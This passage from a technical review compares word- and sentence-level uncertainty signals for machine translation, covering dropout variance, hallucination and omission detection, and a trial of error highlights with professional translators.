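| Number per token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Grade per token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

All of these signals are weak, with AUROCs of 0.62 or less. Stated confidence was about as good as probability and entropy for Aya23 and somewhat better for Llama3-70B. By F1, giving each word a grade was the best method for Llama3-70B but the worst for Aya23, so a developer would have to test the methods on each model.

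Stated confidence is also coarse. Every number the models gave was a multiple of 0.1, and about 97% of Aya23's numbers for words were multiples of 0.2. Asking about one word at a time used 50 to 95 times as many prompt tokens as asking for a single list. The main practical advantage of stated confidence is that it works for models whose probabilities users can't access.

One example shows a typical difference between the two kinds of signal. The mock-archaic English "Plougheth mine feeldes" became a Russian sentence meaning "My fields are being irrigated". The last word is wrong, and the model wrote it in four pieces:

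| Russian text | Probability of each piece | Stated grade | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My" | 0.09 | very certain | right |
| "fields" (two pieces) | 0.88, 0.80 | very certain | right |
| "are being irrigated" (four pieces) | 0.17, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 | very uncertain | wrong |

The stated grades are perfect here. Word probability drops at the start of the wrong verb, but it is even lower for "My", and it is higher for the verb's last three pieces than for anything else in the sentence. The average precision of word probability is 0.49.

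Across the whole test, when word probability flagged part of a word, it flagged on average 29% of the word's pieces for Aya23 and 40% for Llama3-70B. When the models graded each token, the figures were 43% and 77%. Annotators mark whole words, so flagging only part of a word probably lowers word probability's score somewhat without making it less useful to a reader.

Stated confidence had almost no correlation with the internal signals. The highest average correlation was 0.17, between entropy and the confidence scores Llama3-70B gave to words. The two kinds of signal may therefore catch partly different errors. If so, combining them should help, but only modestly. If two signals each had an AUROC of 0.60, followed bell curves and were independent, the best combination would reach only 0.64. Marashian and colleagues did not test a combination.

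Sampling is the closest substitute for dropout in these models. A developer could generate several translations of a sentence and check whether each word recurs, much as Ueffing and colleagues did with lists of candidates in 2003. Neither Sarti and colleagues nor Marashian and colleagues tried this, and the sampling scores that Dinh and Niehues tested apply to whole sentences. A word-level version would need a rule for when words in different translations count as the same, since a synonym or a change of order could make a good word look unstable.

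## Unfamiliar input, invented content and missing words

The word-level tests mostly covered ordinary errors in text the models could handle reasonably well. In everyday use, a system also receives text unlike its training data. It sometimes produces fluent sentences unrelated to the source, or omits part of it. A reader who doesn't know the source language can hardly notice either problem.

### Text far from the training data

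Fomicheva and colleagues compared their Estonian–English model's confidence on familiar and unfamiliar text. The familiar sentences came from the test portion of the model's dataset. To find unfamiliar ones, they used vectors from the model's encoder to measure how far Wikipedia sentences were from the training data, and kept the 500 furthest away.

| Signal | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Change |
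|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, one ordinary pass | −0.440 | −0.445 | −0.005 |
| Mean over dropout passes | −0.592 | −0.685 | −0.093 |

The ordinary probability of a typical token stayed at 0.64, while the dropout mean fell from 0.55 to 0.50. This fits Gal and Ghahramani's warning that ordinary probabilities can stay high on unfamiliar input.

The test has no human ratings, so it doesn't show that the less confident translations were worse. We also can't infer from a difference between two averages how reliably the dropout mean would pick out a single unfamiliar sentence. Some of the fall may come from greater variation between passes, since an average of logarithms penalises variation, but Fomicheva and colleagues don't report the variance for these sentences.

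### Dutch sentences in a German–English system

In *Wat zei je?* (Dutch for "What did you say?"), Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) tested a more extreme case. They trained a model on 4.6 million German–English sentence pairs, then gave it 3,000 German sentences and 3,000 Dutch ones. Dutch shares many words and word pieces with German, so the model could process the Dutch sentences, but its translations of them were mostly meaningless.

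They wanted to measure the variance of the translations themselves. Normally this requires a mean, and a set of sentences has no obvious mean. But the variance of a set of numbers also equals half the average squared difference between two random draws, which requires only a measure of difference. Xiao and colleagues used one minus BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the difference between two translations. With $y^{(i)}$ for the translation that the model writes in dropout pass i, their score is:

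$$\text{BLEUVar} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(1-\text{BLEU}(y^{(i)},y^{(j)})\right)^2$$

They rejected entropy and mutual information because computing either over all possible sentences is infeasible. They don't discuss the variance of a sentence's probability, which Wang and colleagues used in 2019. That variance would have been a poor choice because it is close to zero for any long sentence, whether German or Dutch.

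With ten translations and the scaling Xiao and colleagues use, BLEUVar runs from 0 to 9,000. These are the averages by length of the translation:

| Source | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2,580 | 1,867 | 1,614 | 1,508 | 1,503 | 2,794 |
| Dutch | 4,772 | 5,388 | 5,580 | 6,039 | 6,706 | 7,043 |

The lowest Dutch average is far above the highest German one. On the mixed set, BLEUVar separated the two languages clearly and ranked the translations much better than two scores based on probability. One was the ordinary log-probability, corrected for length. The other averaged the sentence's probability over dropout passes before taking the logarithm.

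The second score also used dropout but gave a weak result, perhaps because it averaged sentence probabilities. Such an average depends almost entirely on the pass that gives the highest probability. If one pass gives a translation a log-probability of −10 and nine others give it −30, the logarithm of the average probability is −12.3, whereas the average of the logarithms is −28. Fomicheva and colleagues averaged logarithms, which may be why their dropout mean reacted to unfamiliar text.

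Dutch input is an easy test in one respect, because the output is often obviously wrong. For a sentence about debtor countries, the model wrote "rival" many times in a row and then a long string of "af". BLEUVar was 8,617, but no reader would have trusted that translation anyway. Xiao and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which they trained a model on 284,000 pairs of news commentary and had it translate European Parliament debates. BLEUVar again did much better than both probability scores.

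The advantage disappeared on familiar text when training data were plentiful. For an English–German model trained on the full 4.6 million pairs, log-probability was slightly better than either dropout score, but with only 50,000 pairs, BLEUVar was clearly better.

Like D-Lex-Sim, BLEUVar counts harmless rewording as disagreement and can't show which word is wrong. For a German sentence meaning that vegan dishes are for everyone, the dropout translations included "Basically vegan dishes are for everyone" and "Essentially, vegan dishes are available for everyone". The score was 3,122, about twice the average for German sentences of medium length.

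### Fluent sentences with no basis in the source

Researchers call translated content with no basis in the source a hallucination. In one example from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), a German sentence invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view. The model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

Their model had 77 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They trained it on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million German–English pairs, removed noisy pairs from the rest, and had it translate what remained. Professional translators then labelled 3,415 of the translations that various detectors ranked worst. Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had lesser errors and 294 were hallucinations. Among the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached from the source, 90 were strongly but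 not fully detached, and 86 repeated words or phrases over and over.

The probability signal was the average log-probability from one ordinary pass. For the dropout signal, Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten translations with dropout on and measured their average similarity to the original translation. Dropout similarity detected a good share of the hallucinations, so most hallucinations were unstable. But probability detected most of the same ones and did better overall. It was the best detector that needed no reference translation, and was about as good as COMET, a trained quality measure that uses one.

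Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, give AUROC figures for the same data. They compared their own method only with the two best internal signals from the first study, so dropout similarity is missing:

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
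| Average log-probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Unusual attention patterns | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| CometKiwi, a trained quality estimator | 87.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 |
| LaBSE, similarity to the source | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

LaBSE is a separate model that turns sentences in different languages into vectors, so software can compare their meanings. It detected every type of hallucination better than log-probability did. Log-probability did worst on repetitive translations, probably because a phrase that has already occurred several times is easy to predict.

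Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) report precision on this dataset in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*. With a cutoff that caught 90% of the hallucinations, only 13.9% of the translations flagged by log-probability were hallucinations, compared with 25.9% for LaBSE. Some of the other flagged translations would have contained lesser errors. The set is also harder than ordinary text, because even its correct translations had been rated suspicious by at least one detector.

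Dropout was more useful for repair. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took 200 translations with low log-probabilities, used dropout to generate ten alternatives to each, and used a trained quality estimator to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by two thirds. In most cases, then, a slightly altered version of the network could translate the sentence correctly.

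### Eighteen translation directions

In *HalOmi* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues tested whether these results hold for other languages. They used a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB in 18 translation directions, including to and from Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Professional translators marked hallucinated words in the translation and omitted words in the source. The dataset has 2,865 examples, according to *OTTAWA* (2024).

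The researchers graded each sentence by how much of it was hallucinated or omitted, and scored the signals with a version of AUROC that covers several grades. The averages over all directions were:

| Signal | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Influence of the source on each translated word | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Use of each source word in the translation | 0.58 | 0.77 |
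| Unusual attention patterns | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The attention method had beaten log-probability on German–English, but here it was close to chance at detecting hallucinations. Log-probability was the most consistent internal signal across translation directions. BLASER 2.0-QE, a newer similarity model, matched the best methods for well-resourced languages and beat them for the others.

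For single words, the order of the internal signals changed. The influence of the source on a word identified hallucinated words better than the word's probability did, and combining the two was better still. Dale and colleagues also tried a contrastive score, which subtracts the log-probability the model gives the same word when the source is empty:

$$\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \varnothing)$$

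Suppose, after "The staff were very friendly and", the model gives "helpful" a probability of 0.95 with the source and 0.94 without it. The difference in log-probability is only 0.01, a sign that the word came from the English context alone. A word whose probability rises from 0.001 without the source to 0.50 with it has a difference of 6.2. For well-resourced languages, this difference found hallucinated words better than plain log-probability. Computing it takes only one extra pass with an empty source.

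Neither *HalOmi* nor the 2022 haystack study tested the variance of a word's probability or surprisal. The evidence that hallucinations are unstable comes from comparing whole translations, so it doesn't show whether surprisal variance would highlight the invented words.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often use a separate similarity model to detect hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER 2.0-QE to collect hallucinated translations as training examples of what to avoid. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares the vectors of translations with those of references.

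Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, argue that probability is a poor guide to mistakes when a model translates from a language with little training data into English. The model has learned English well but gets only a weak signal from the source, so it can produce a very probable English sentence that does not reflect the source.

A detector for Sinhala–English was trained using correct translations that had been altered, for example by swapping names, changing numbers or replacing words with their opposites. Its AUROC on altered sentences was 0.970, and fell to chance when the Sinhala sources were removed or shuffled. Across the output of eight translation systems, the share of words the detector flagged had a rank correlation of only −0.10 to −0.44 with log-probability. The two signals therefore flag partly different sentences, but the detector's flags are not human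 labels, so this does not show which signal is right.

The results in *HalOmi* count somewhat against the argument, since log-probability held up fairly well on languages with little data. The study also gives reason to be careful with artificial errors. When Dale and colleagues provoked hallucinations by weakening the decoder's attention to the source, log-probability fell from 0.79 to 0.72 and the source-influence score rose from 0.74 to 0.83, reversing their ranking. The Sinhala sentences are artificial in a different way, but they could also be misleading.

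### Why omissions escape word scores

All the signals in the word-level tests score words that appear in the translation, so they can't score an omitted word. The words that remain can all be correct, probable and stable.

*HalOmi* gives an English–Spanish example of this problem. The first sentence of the source says that the discovery of a man's tomb in 1922 made him a celebrity, and the second says that this tomb, unlike many others, had not been robbed. The model translated only the first. Its output had an average log-probability of −0.66, higher than the −0.74 of a complete and correct translation in the same set of examples.

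The model's main mistake here was stopping too early, so only the probability of the end-of-sentence token would directly reflect it. Even a probability of 0.10 for that token would lower the average log-probability of a 20-token translation by only about 0.12. Users never see the token, and Kumar and Sarawagi found that its probability can be badly calibrated. When a model skips something in the middle, the next word may have a lower probability, but flagging that word would mark a correct word as a mistake.

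Dropout can expose an omission if some passes restore the missing content, as happened with "however" in one of the Estonian examples. The variance of the words in the translation might not reveal the omission, because those words can be appropriate with or without the missing one.

Scoring the source words is a better way to detect omissions. Dale and colleagues measured how much each source word contributed to the translation, then averaged over the source words. This average scored 0.77 for detecting omissions, compared with 0.56 for log-probability. In the tomb example, the average contribution was 0.29 for the translation with missing words and 0.56 for the complete one. LaBSE similarity was also lower for the incomplete translation, at 0.79 compared with 0.95.

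To find the individual missing words, Dale and colleagues also swapped the two sentences and force-decoded the source as if it were a translation of the translation. A source word with no counterpart should then get a low probability, so word probability can help detect omissions if the model can translate in both directions. Source-word contributions still worked better, and combining the two signals improved the result further. The swapped pair could also be run through repeated dropout passes, but they did not try this.

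Source-side scores can also raise false alarms, because a good translation need not preserve every word. The Spanish translation of "Most televisions are made in a way to please the general public" left out "in a way". The annotators marked this as an omission, although the meaning hardly changed.

### Mistakes learned from the training data

Errors that are both probable and stable, like word E in the earlier invented example, can come from the training data. Suppose a developer trains a German–English model mostly on recipes, and *Gericht* means "dish" in 95% of the sentences that look alike to the model. If f is that share and p is the probability of "dish", the average loss is:

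$$L(p) = -f\log p - (1-f)\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest when p = f, so training pushes the probability of "dish" towards 0.95. If the model has not learned to use the context in the sentence about the file and the court, it will output "dish" there with high confidence.

Dropout gives little protection. It was already on during training, so the thinned networks all learned roughly the same answer from the same recipes, and running them again after training produces high probabilities with little variation. An ensemble of models trained separately on the same data would have the same problem.

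The recipes are correct but unrepresentative translations. Errors in the training data can have similar effects. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) showed that particular patterns of noise in the data can produce both detached and repetitive hallucinations.

The German–English study found some signs of this. The fully detached hallucinations included only 44 different sentences. Four were exact copies of training sentences, and the others contained long passages common in the training data. Fully detached hallucinations were also the hardest to repair with dropout, which suggests that they were unusually stable.

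Log-probability still detected them with an AUROC of 95.6, however, so they were not especially probable. Like the copied sentences that Ott and colleagues described, a memorised sentence may start with improbable words and then become easy to predict. The study may also understate the number of confident errors, because annotators saw only translations that at least one detector had ranked among the worst.

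The contrastive score could help with memorised sentences, because their words stay probable when the source is empty. It would not help with "dish", which would be very unlikely without *Gericht* in the source and so would score as well supported. LaBSE missed most errors that were not hallucinations in the 2022 comparison by Dale and colleagues. Finding a wrong meaning that a model has learned confidently therefore requires a detector trained on other data, preferably including errors marked by people, or a translator who checks the source.

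## A trial with professional translators

The previous comparisons judged a signal by how well it matched labels. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested with 42 professional translators whether a signal helps people correct translations. Some of them edited machine translations in which suspect words were marked using surprisal variance.

### Four groups of editors

The 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB translated 413 segments, mostly single sentences, from English into Italian and Dutch. Roughly half the segments came from social media and half from biomedical abstracts. To get difficult texts, the researchers kept only documents in which the trained detector XCOMET-XXL found at least three errors.

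For each language, three translators edited the texts first, twelve others did the main task of 325 segments, and six more judged the results. The twelve worked in four groups of three:

- no highlights
- highlights from surprisal variance over ten dropout passes
- highlights from XCOMET-XXL
- consensus highlights, on text that at least two of the three earlier editors had changed

Each group had one fast, one average and one slow translator, as measured on a practice task. Highlights were either minor or major. A consensus highlight was major if all three earlier editors had changed the text. The researchers did not tell the translators where their highlights came from.

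They also planted the same 13 serious errors in the Dutch and Italian translations. In one Dutch abstract, they deleted the word for "no" from "no significant differences were found". In an Italian one, they replaced the enzyme alkaline phosphatase with a protein kinase.

### Choosing the signal

Before the trial, Sarti and colleagues compared plain surprisal with surprisal variance as predictors of what editors change. They used the consensus of the three earlier editors as labels for the trial texts, and existing post-edits for DivEMT. The average precisions were:

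| Signal | DivEMT, Italian | DivEMT, Dutch | Trial texts, Italian | Trial texts, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Surprisal variance | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| XCOMET-XXL, yes or no | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The surprisal scores are suspiciously low. They are worse than chance, which is 0.25 on the Italian part of DivEMT and 0.28 on the Dutch part. In the later accuracy study by Sarti and colleagues, surprisal variance scored about the same as here, but surprisal scored 0.34 and 0.36.

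The first evaluation may have ranked the tokens backwards, treating the most probable ones as the most suspicious. If the token scores roughly follow bell curves, reversing a ranking that achieves 0.34 on the Italian data gives about 0.20, close to the 0.18 in the table. This is hard to check because Sarti and colleagues' public code repository still lists the script that generated the highlights as "TODO".

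Variance would probably still have scored higher, but by about 0.05 on DivEMT instead of 0.23. No group saw highlights based on plain surprisal, so the trial can't show whether variance makes better highlights than word probability.

To turn the variances into highlights, the researchers set two cutoffs so that the shares of words with minor and major highlights would match XCOMET's. They also extended each highlight from the flagged token to the whole word. In the finished texts, however, variance highlights covered 16% of the Italian characters and 20% of the Dutch ones, compared with 12% for XCOMET in both languages. Extending the highlights may be the reason, since one flagged token is enough to highlight a long word. The extra coverage gave the variance highlights more chances to overlap with an error.

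### Speed

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Translators who were fast or slow in the practice task remained so, whatever highlights they saw. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time, but only 41% when the researchers left out the translator and the segment.

Almost all of the fastest Dutch translators, those working at more than 300 characters per minute, had either no highlights or consensus highlights. Sarti and colleagues take this as a sign that less accurate highlights slow people down, but only a few translators worked this fast.

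The results for Italian are confusing. Sarti and colleagues write that highlights significantly increased the Italian translators' editing speed. However, in their statistical model of editing time, the terms for Italian translators with highlights are all positive, which would mean slower work. That would also fit the amount of editing, since Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without.

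After the main task, every translator edited a final batch without highlights. Two thirds of the translators who had seen highlights in the main task had been slower with them than without them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, two thirds had been faster with them, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators spend a long time checking terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix an awkward phrase in a post quickly. However, the final batch contained different texts, and only 16 of its segments were biomedical, so some of the difference may come from the texts themselves.

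### What the translators changed

Translators were two to five times more likely to edit highlighted text than unhighlighted text. That doesn't prove the highlights were accurate, because a highlight can prompt an edit that the translator would not otherwise have made. Sarti and colleagues therefore also checked how much of the same text the translators without highlights had edited:

| Language and highlights | Highlighted text edited by those who saw the highlights | Same text edited by those who saw none | Share of edits inside highlights |
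|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, variance | 25% | 11% | about 31% |
| Italian, XCOMET | 28% | 14% | 22% |
| Italian, consensus | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| Dutch, variance | 20% | 22% | 36% |
| Dutch, XCOMET | 24% | 28% | 33% |
| Dutch, consensus | 26% | 28% | 53% |

All figures are based on character counts. This makes the highlights look less precise than they are, because changing the ending of a highlighted word counts as editing only part of it. Sarti and colleagues report that 21% of Italian edits fell inside variance highlights, but their other figures imply about 31%, which agrees with the 29% and 33% they give for the two kinds of text.

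The middle column is the fairest test of the highlights. Random highlights would have scored 6% in Italian and 16% in Dutch. Variance scored higher than that in both languages but was less precise than XCOMET. With either kind of machine highlight, translators made most of their edits outside the highlighted text.

One danger is that people skip whatever has no highlight. These are the shares of unhighlighted text that translators edited, with the share of the same text edited by the group without highlights in brackets:

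| Texts | Variance | XCOMET | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biomedical | 8% (2%) | 11% (2%) | 5% (2%) |
| Italian, social media | 14% (7%) | 18% (6%) | 13% (4%) |
| Dutch, biomedical | 7% (8%) | 6% (9%) | 5% (8%) |
| Dutch, social media | 11% (17%) | 8% (17%) | 7% (15%) |

Italian translators with highlights edited more of the text, both highlighted and unhighlighted. The highlights may have made them suspicious of the whole translation, or these nine people may simply edit more than the three in the other group. Dutch translators with highlights edited less of the unhighlighted text, as if they trusted it. Sarti and colleagues propose that cultural factors could explain this difference.

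### Three people per group

A much simpler explanation for the Dutch pattern is one unusual translator. The results by speed group include exactly one translator without highlights per group in each language, so they reveal how much text each of these six people edited:

| Translator without highlights | Italian, biomedical | Italian, social media | Dutch, biomedical | Dutch, social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
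| Fast | 1% | 7% | 2% | 7% |
| Average | 5% | 14% | 19% | 32% |
| Slow | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The average-speed Dutch translator edited far more than anyone else. Without that person, the mean for the Dutch group without highlights would fall from 10% to 6% on biomedical texts and from 19% to about 12% on social media. The Dutch groups with highlights edited 8% to 9% on biomedical texts and 10% to 13% on social media, so the apparent drop in editing would disappear.

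The Italian increase is sturdier, since it appears at all three speeds. It still depends on a baseline of three people.

Everyone in the trial edited the same 325 segments, which gives a fairly precise picture of each translator. More segments would not reduce the differences between people, though. Even if highlights had no effect, all three translators in one group would outscore all three in another by chance in one of every 20 comparisons. A large effect that appeared in both languages would still be clear, but the trial could easily miss a speed gain of 5% or 10%. The lack of a consistent speed effect is therefore evidence against a large benefit but does not rule out a small one.

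### The planted errors

The planted errors are the clearest test, because nobody can dismiss them as matters of taste. Each group had six translators across the two languages, and so 78 chances to correct one:

| Highlights | Errors highlighted, Italian | Errors highlighted, Dutch | Corrected, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44% |
| Variance | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 60% |
| XCOMET | 8 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 60% |
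| Consensus | 5 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 63% |

Surprisal variance found every planted error, but the test favored this method. The researchers inserted the errors and then had NLLB score the altered text, and a model's probabilities reveal inserted errors more easily than the model's own mistakes. XCOMET did not have this advantage, and it highlighted less text.

Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of the errors than those without. If all 78 chances to correct an error were independent, a gap of that size would arise by luck only about one time in 20. But those chances came from six people per group, so the evidence is weaker than that.

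Translators often left highlighted errors uncorrected. Variance highlighted ten more of the 26 errors than XCOMET did, yet the groups using the two kinds of highlights corrected the same share. The deleted "no" had a variance highlight in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw it restored the negation, compared with three of the six who saw no highlights. A reader cannot tell from a highlight on a neighbouring word that something is missing. Variance also highlighted a wrong acronym in both languages, but five of the six translators did not correct it.

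Translators may also overlook errors that aren't highlighted. XCOMET missed three of the planted errors in both languages, and translators with its highlights left 64% of these uncorrected. The group without highlights left 61%, so there is little sign that these omissions did harm overall. One of the three errors, an added piece of text, is more worrying, because all six translators without highlights corrected it but only three of the six with XCOMET highlights did.

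### Quality of the finished translations

The judges marked errors in 148 segments, both in the raw machine translation and in every edited version. These are the average numbers of errors left per translator:

| Version | Italian, major | Italian, minor | Dutch, major | Dutch, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| Edited, no highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Edited, variance | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |
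| Edited, XCOMET | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
| Edited, consensus | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |

The ranking of the groups by major errors nearly reverses between the two languages. The group with consensus highlights had the fewest major errors in Italian and the most in Dutch, while the variance group had the most in Italian and the fewest in Dutch. Across both languages, neither kind of machine highlight reduced the number of major errors, which was 60 with variance and 58 with XCOMET, compared with 43 without highlights and 38 with consensus.

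The Italian result for variance is hard to attribute to the highlights. That group's translations averaged 24 major mistranslations after editing, compared with 21 in the raw output. Either the editors introduced errors or the judges were stricter with some versions than others, and both problems would add noise to the whole table.

The judges also scored each segment from 0 to 100. After editing, most segments in every group scored close to 100, which left little room for highlights to improve the scores. The group without highlights scored slightly lower on social media posts.

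### What the translators thought

After the main task, translators rated statements about the highlights from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Averaging the individual answers over the six people in each group gives:

| Statement about the highlights | Variance | XCOMET | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were accurate | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| They were useful | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| They made me more productive | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
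| They improved my translations | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| They required extra effort | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| They influenced my edits | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| They revealed errors I would have missed | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Translators gave the dropout-variance highlights the best ratings for usefulness, productivity and quality, though none of these ratings averaged above 3, the neutral score. They rated the consensus highlights, which came from colleagues' edits, as no more accurate than the variance highlights.

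Several translators complained about false alarms. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction", and others ignored them after noticing errors that weren't highlighted. Only one translator with consensus highlights found they made the work faster and easier.

Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors, although the groups with highlights corrected more of the planted errors. The translators may not have noticed the help, or the groups may have differed for other reasons.

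### Why consensus highlights helped so little

The consensus highlights, which Sarti and colleagues treat as a best case for future detectors, are a best case for predicting edits, and not every edit corrects an error. Translators who saw no highlights edited only 18% of the consensus text in Italian and 28% in Dutch. The highlights also missed serious errors whenever at least two of the three earlier editors overlooked them, as happened with eight of the 13 planted errors in Italian. A detector that marked every real error and nothing else might have done better than the consensus highlights.

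Even that detector would save only part of the work. Suppose an editor spends 60 seconds on a segment, 35 comparing it with the source and 25 choosing and typing corrections. Highlights can shorten the comparison only if the editor skips the unmarked text, which is unsafe unless the detector misses almost no errors. They don't shorten the correction, because they don't show what is wrong or how to fix it.

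Small gains in detection accuracy therefore look unimportant for professional editing. On these translations, using surprisal variance instead of surprisal raised average precision by about 0.03. Consensus highlights predicted edits much better than machine highlights did, but switching to them had no consistent effect on speed or quality. The results might differ for people who can't read the source language, since they have no other way to spot a mistranslation. Sarti and colleagues recommend testing highlights with language learners and non-professionals.

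### Other trials

In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) tested artificial highlights on English–German translations of Wikipedia text. They found that the detectors of the time were not accurate enough to make editors more productive, but they assumed that sufficiently accurate highlights would help and offered their results as a target for later detectors. The consensus group's results in the 2025 trial cast some doubt on that assumption, although the consensus highlights may still have fallen short of the target.

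There is little evidence from commercial use. According to Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing*, the translation company Unbabel reports that highlights improved the quality of its delivered translations, but it has no data on editing time. Unbabel sells this kind of technology, so its report is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

Another approach, suggested by Sarti and colleagues, is to show a correction along with the highlight. The editing tool in *TranslationCorrect* (2025) does this, using a language model to mark error spans and propose replacements. Its user study used a standard questionnaire on mental workload and compared the tool with a spreadsheet, where participants marked errors by hand, using colours for the error type and bold for major errors. Because the tool differs from a spreadsheet in many ways, that comparison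 can't isolate the effect of the suggested corrections. A better test would give two groups the same highlights and show the corrections to only one.
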